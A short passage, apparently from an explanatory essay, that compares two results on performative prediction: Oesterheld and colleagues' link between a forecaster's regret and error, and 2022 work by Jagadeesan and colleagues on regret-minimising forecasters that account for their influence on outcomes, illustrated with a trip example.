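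Oesterheld and colleagues use the first assumption and prove that a forecaster's average regret then shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does. They contrast this with 2022 work by Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which forecasters that minimise regret converge on the reports that score best when their influence on the outcome is counted. A single trip isn't enough to calculate either kind of regret. The first requires the true chance of turning back after the report the forecaster made, and the second requires that chance for every report it could have made.
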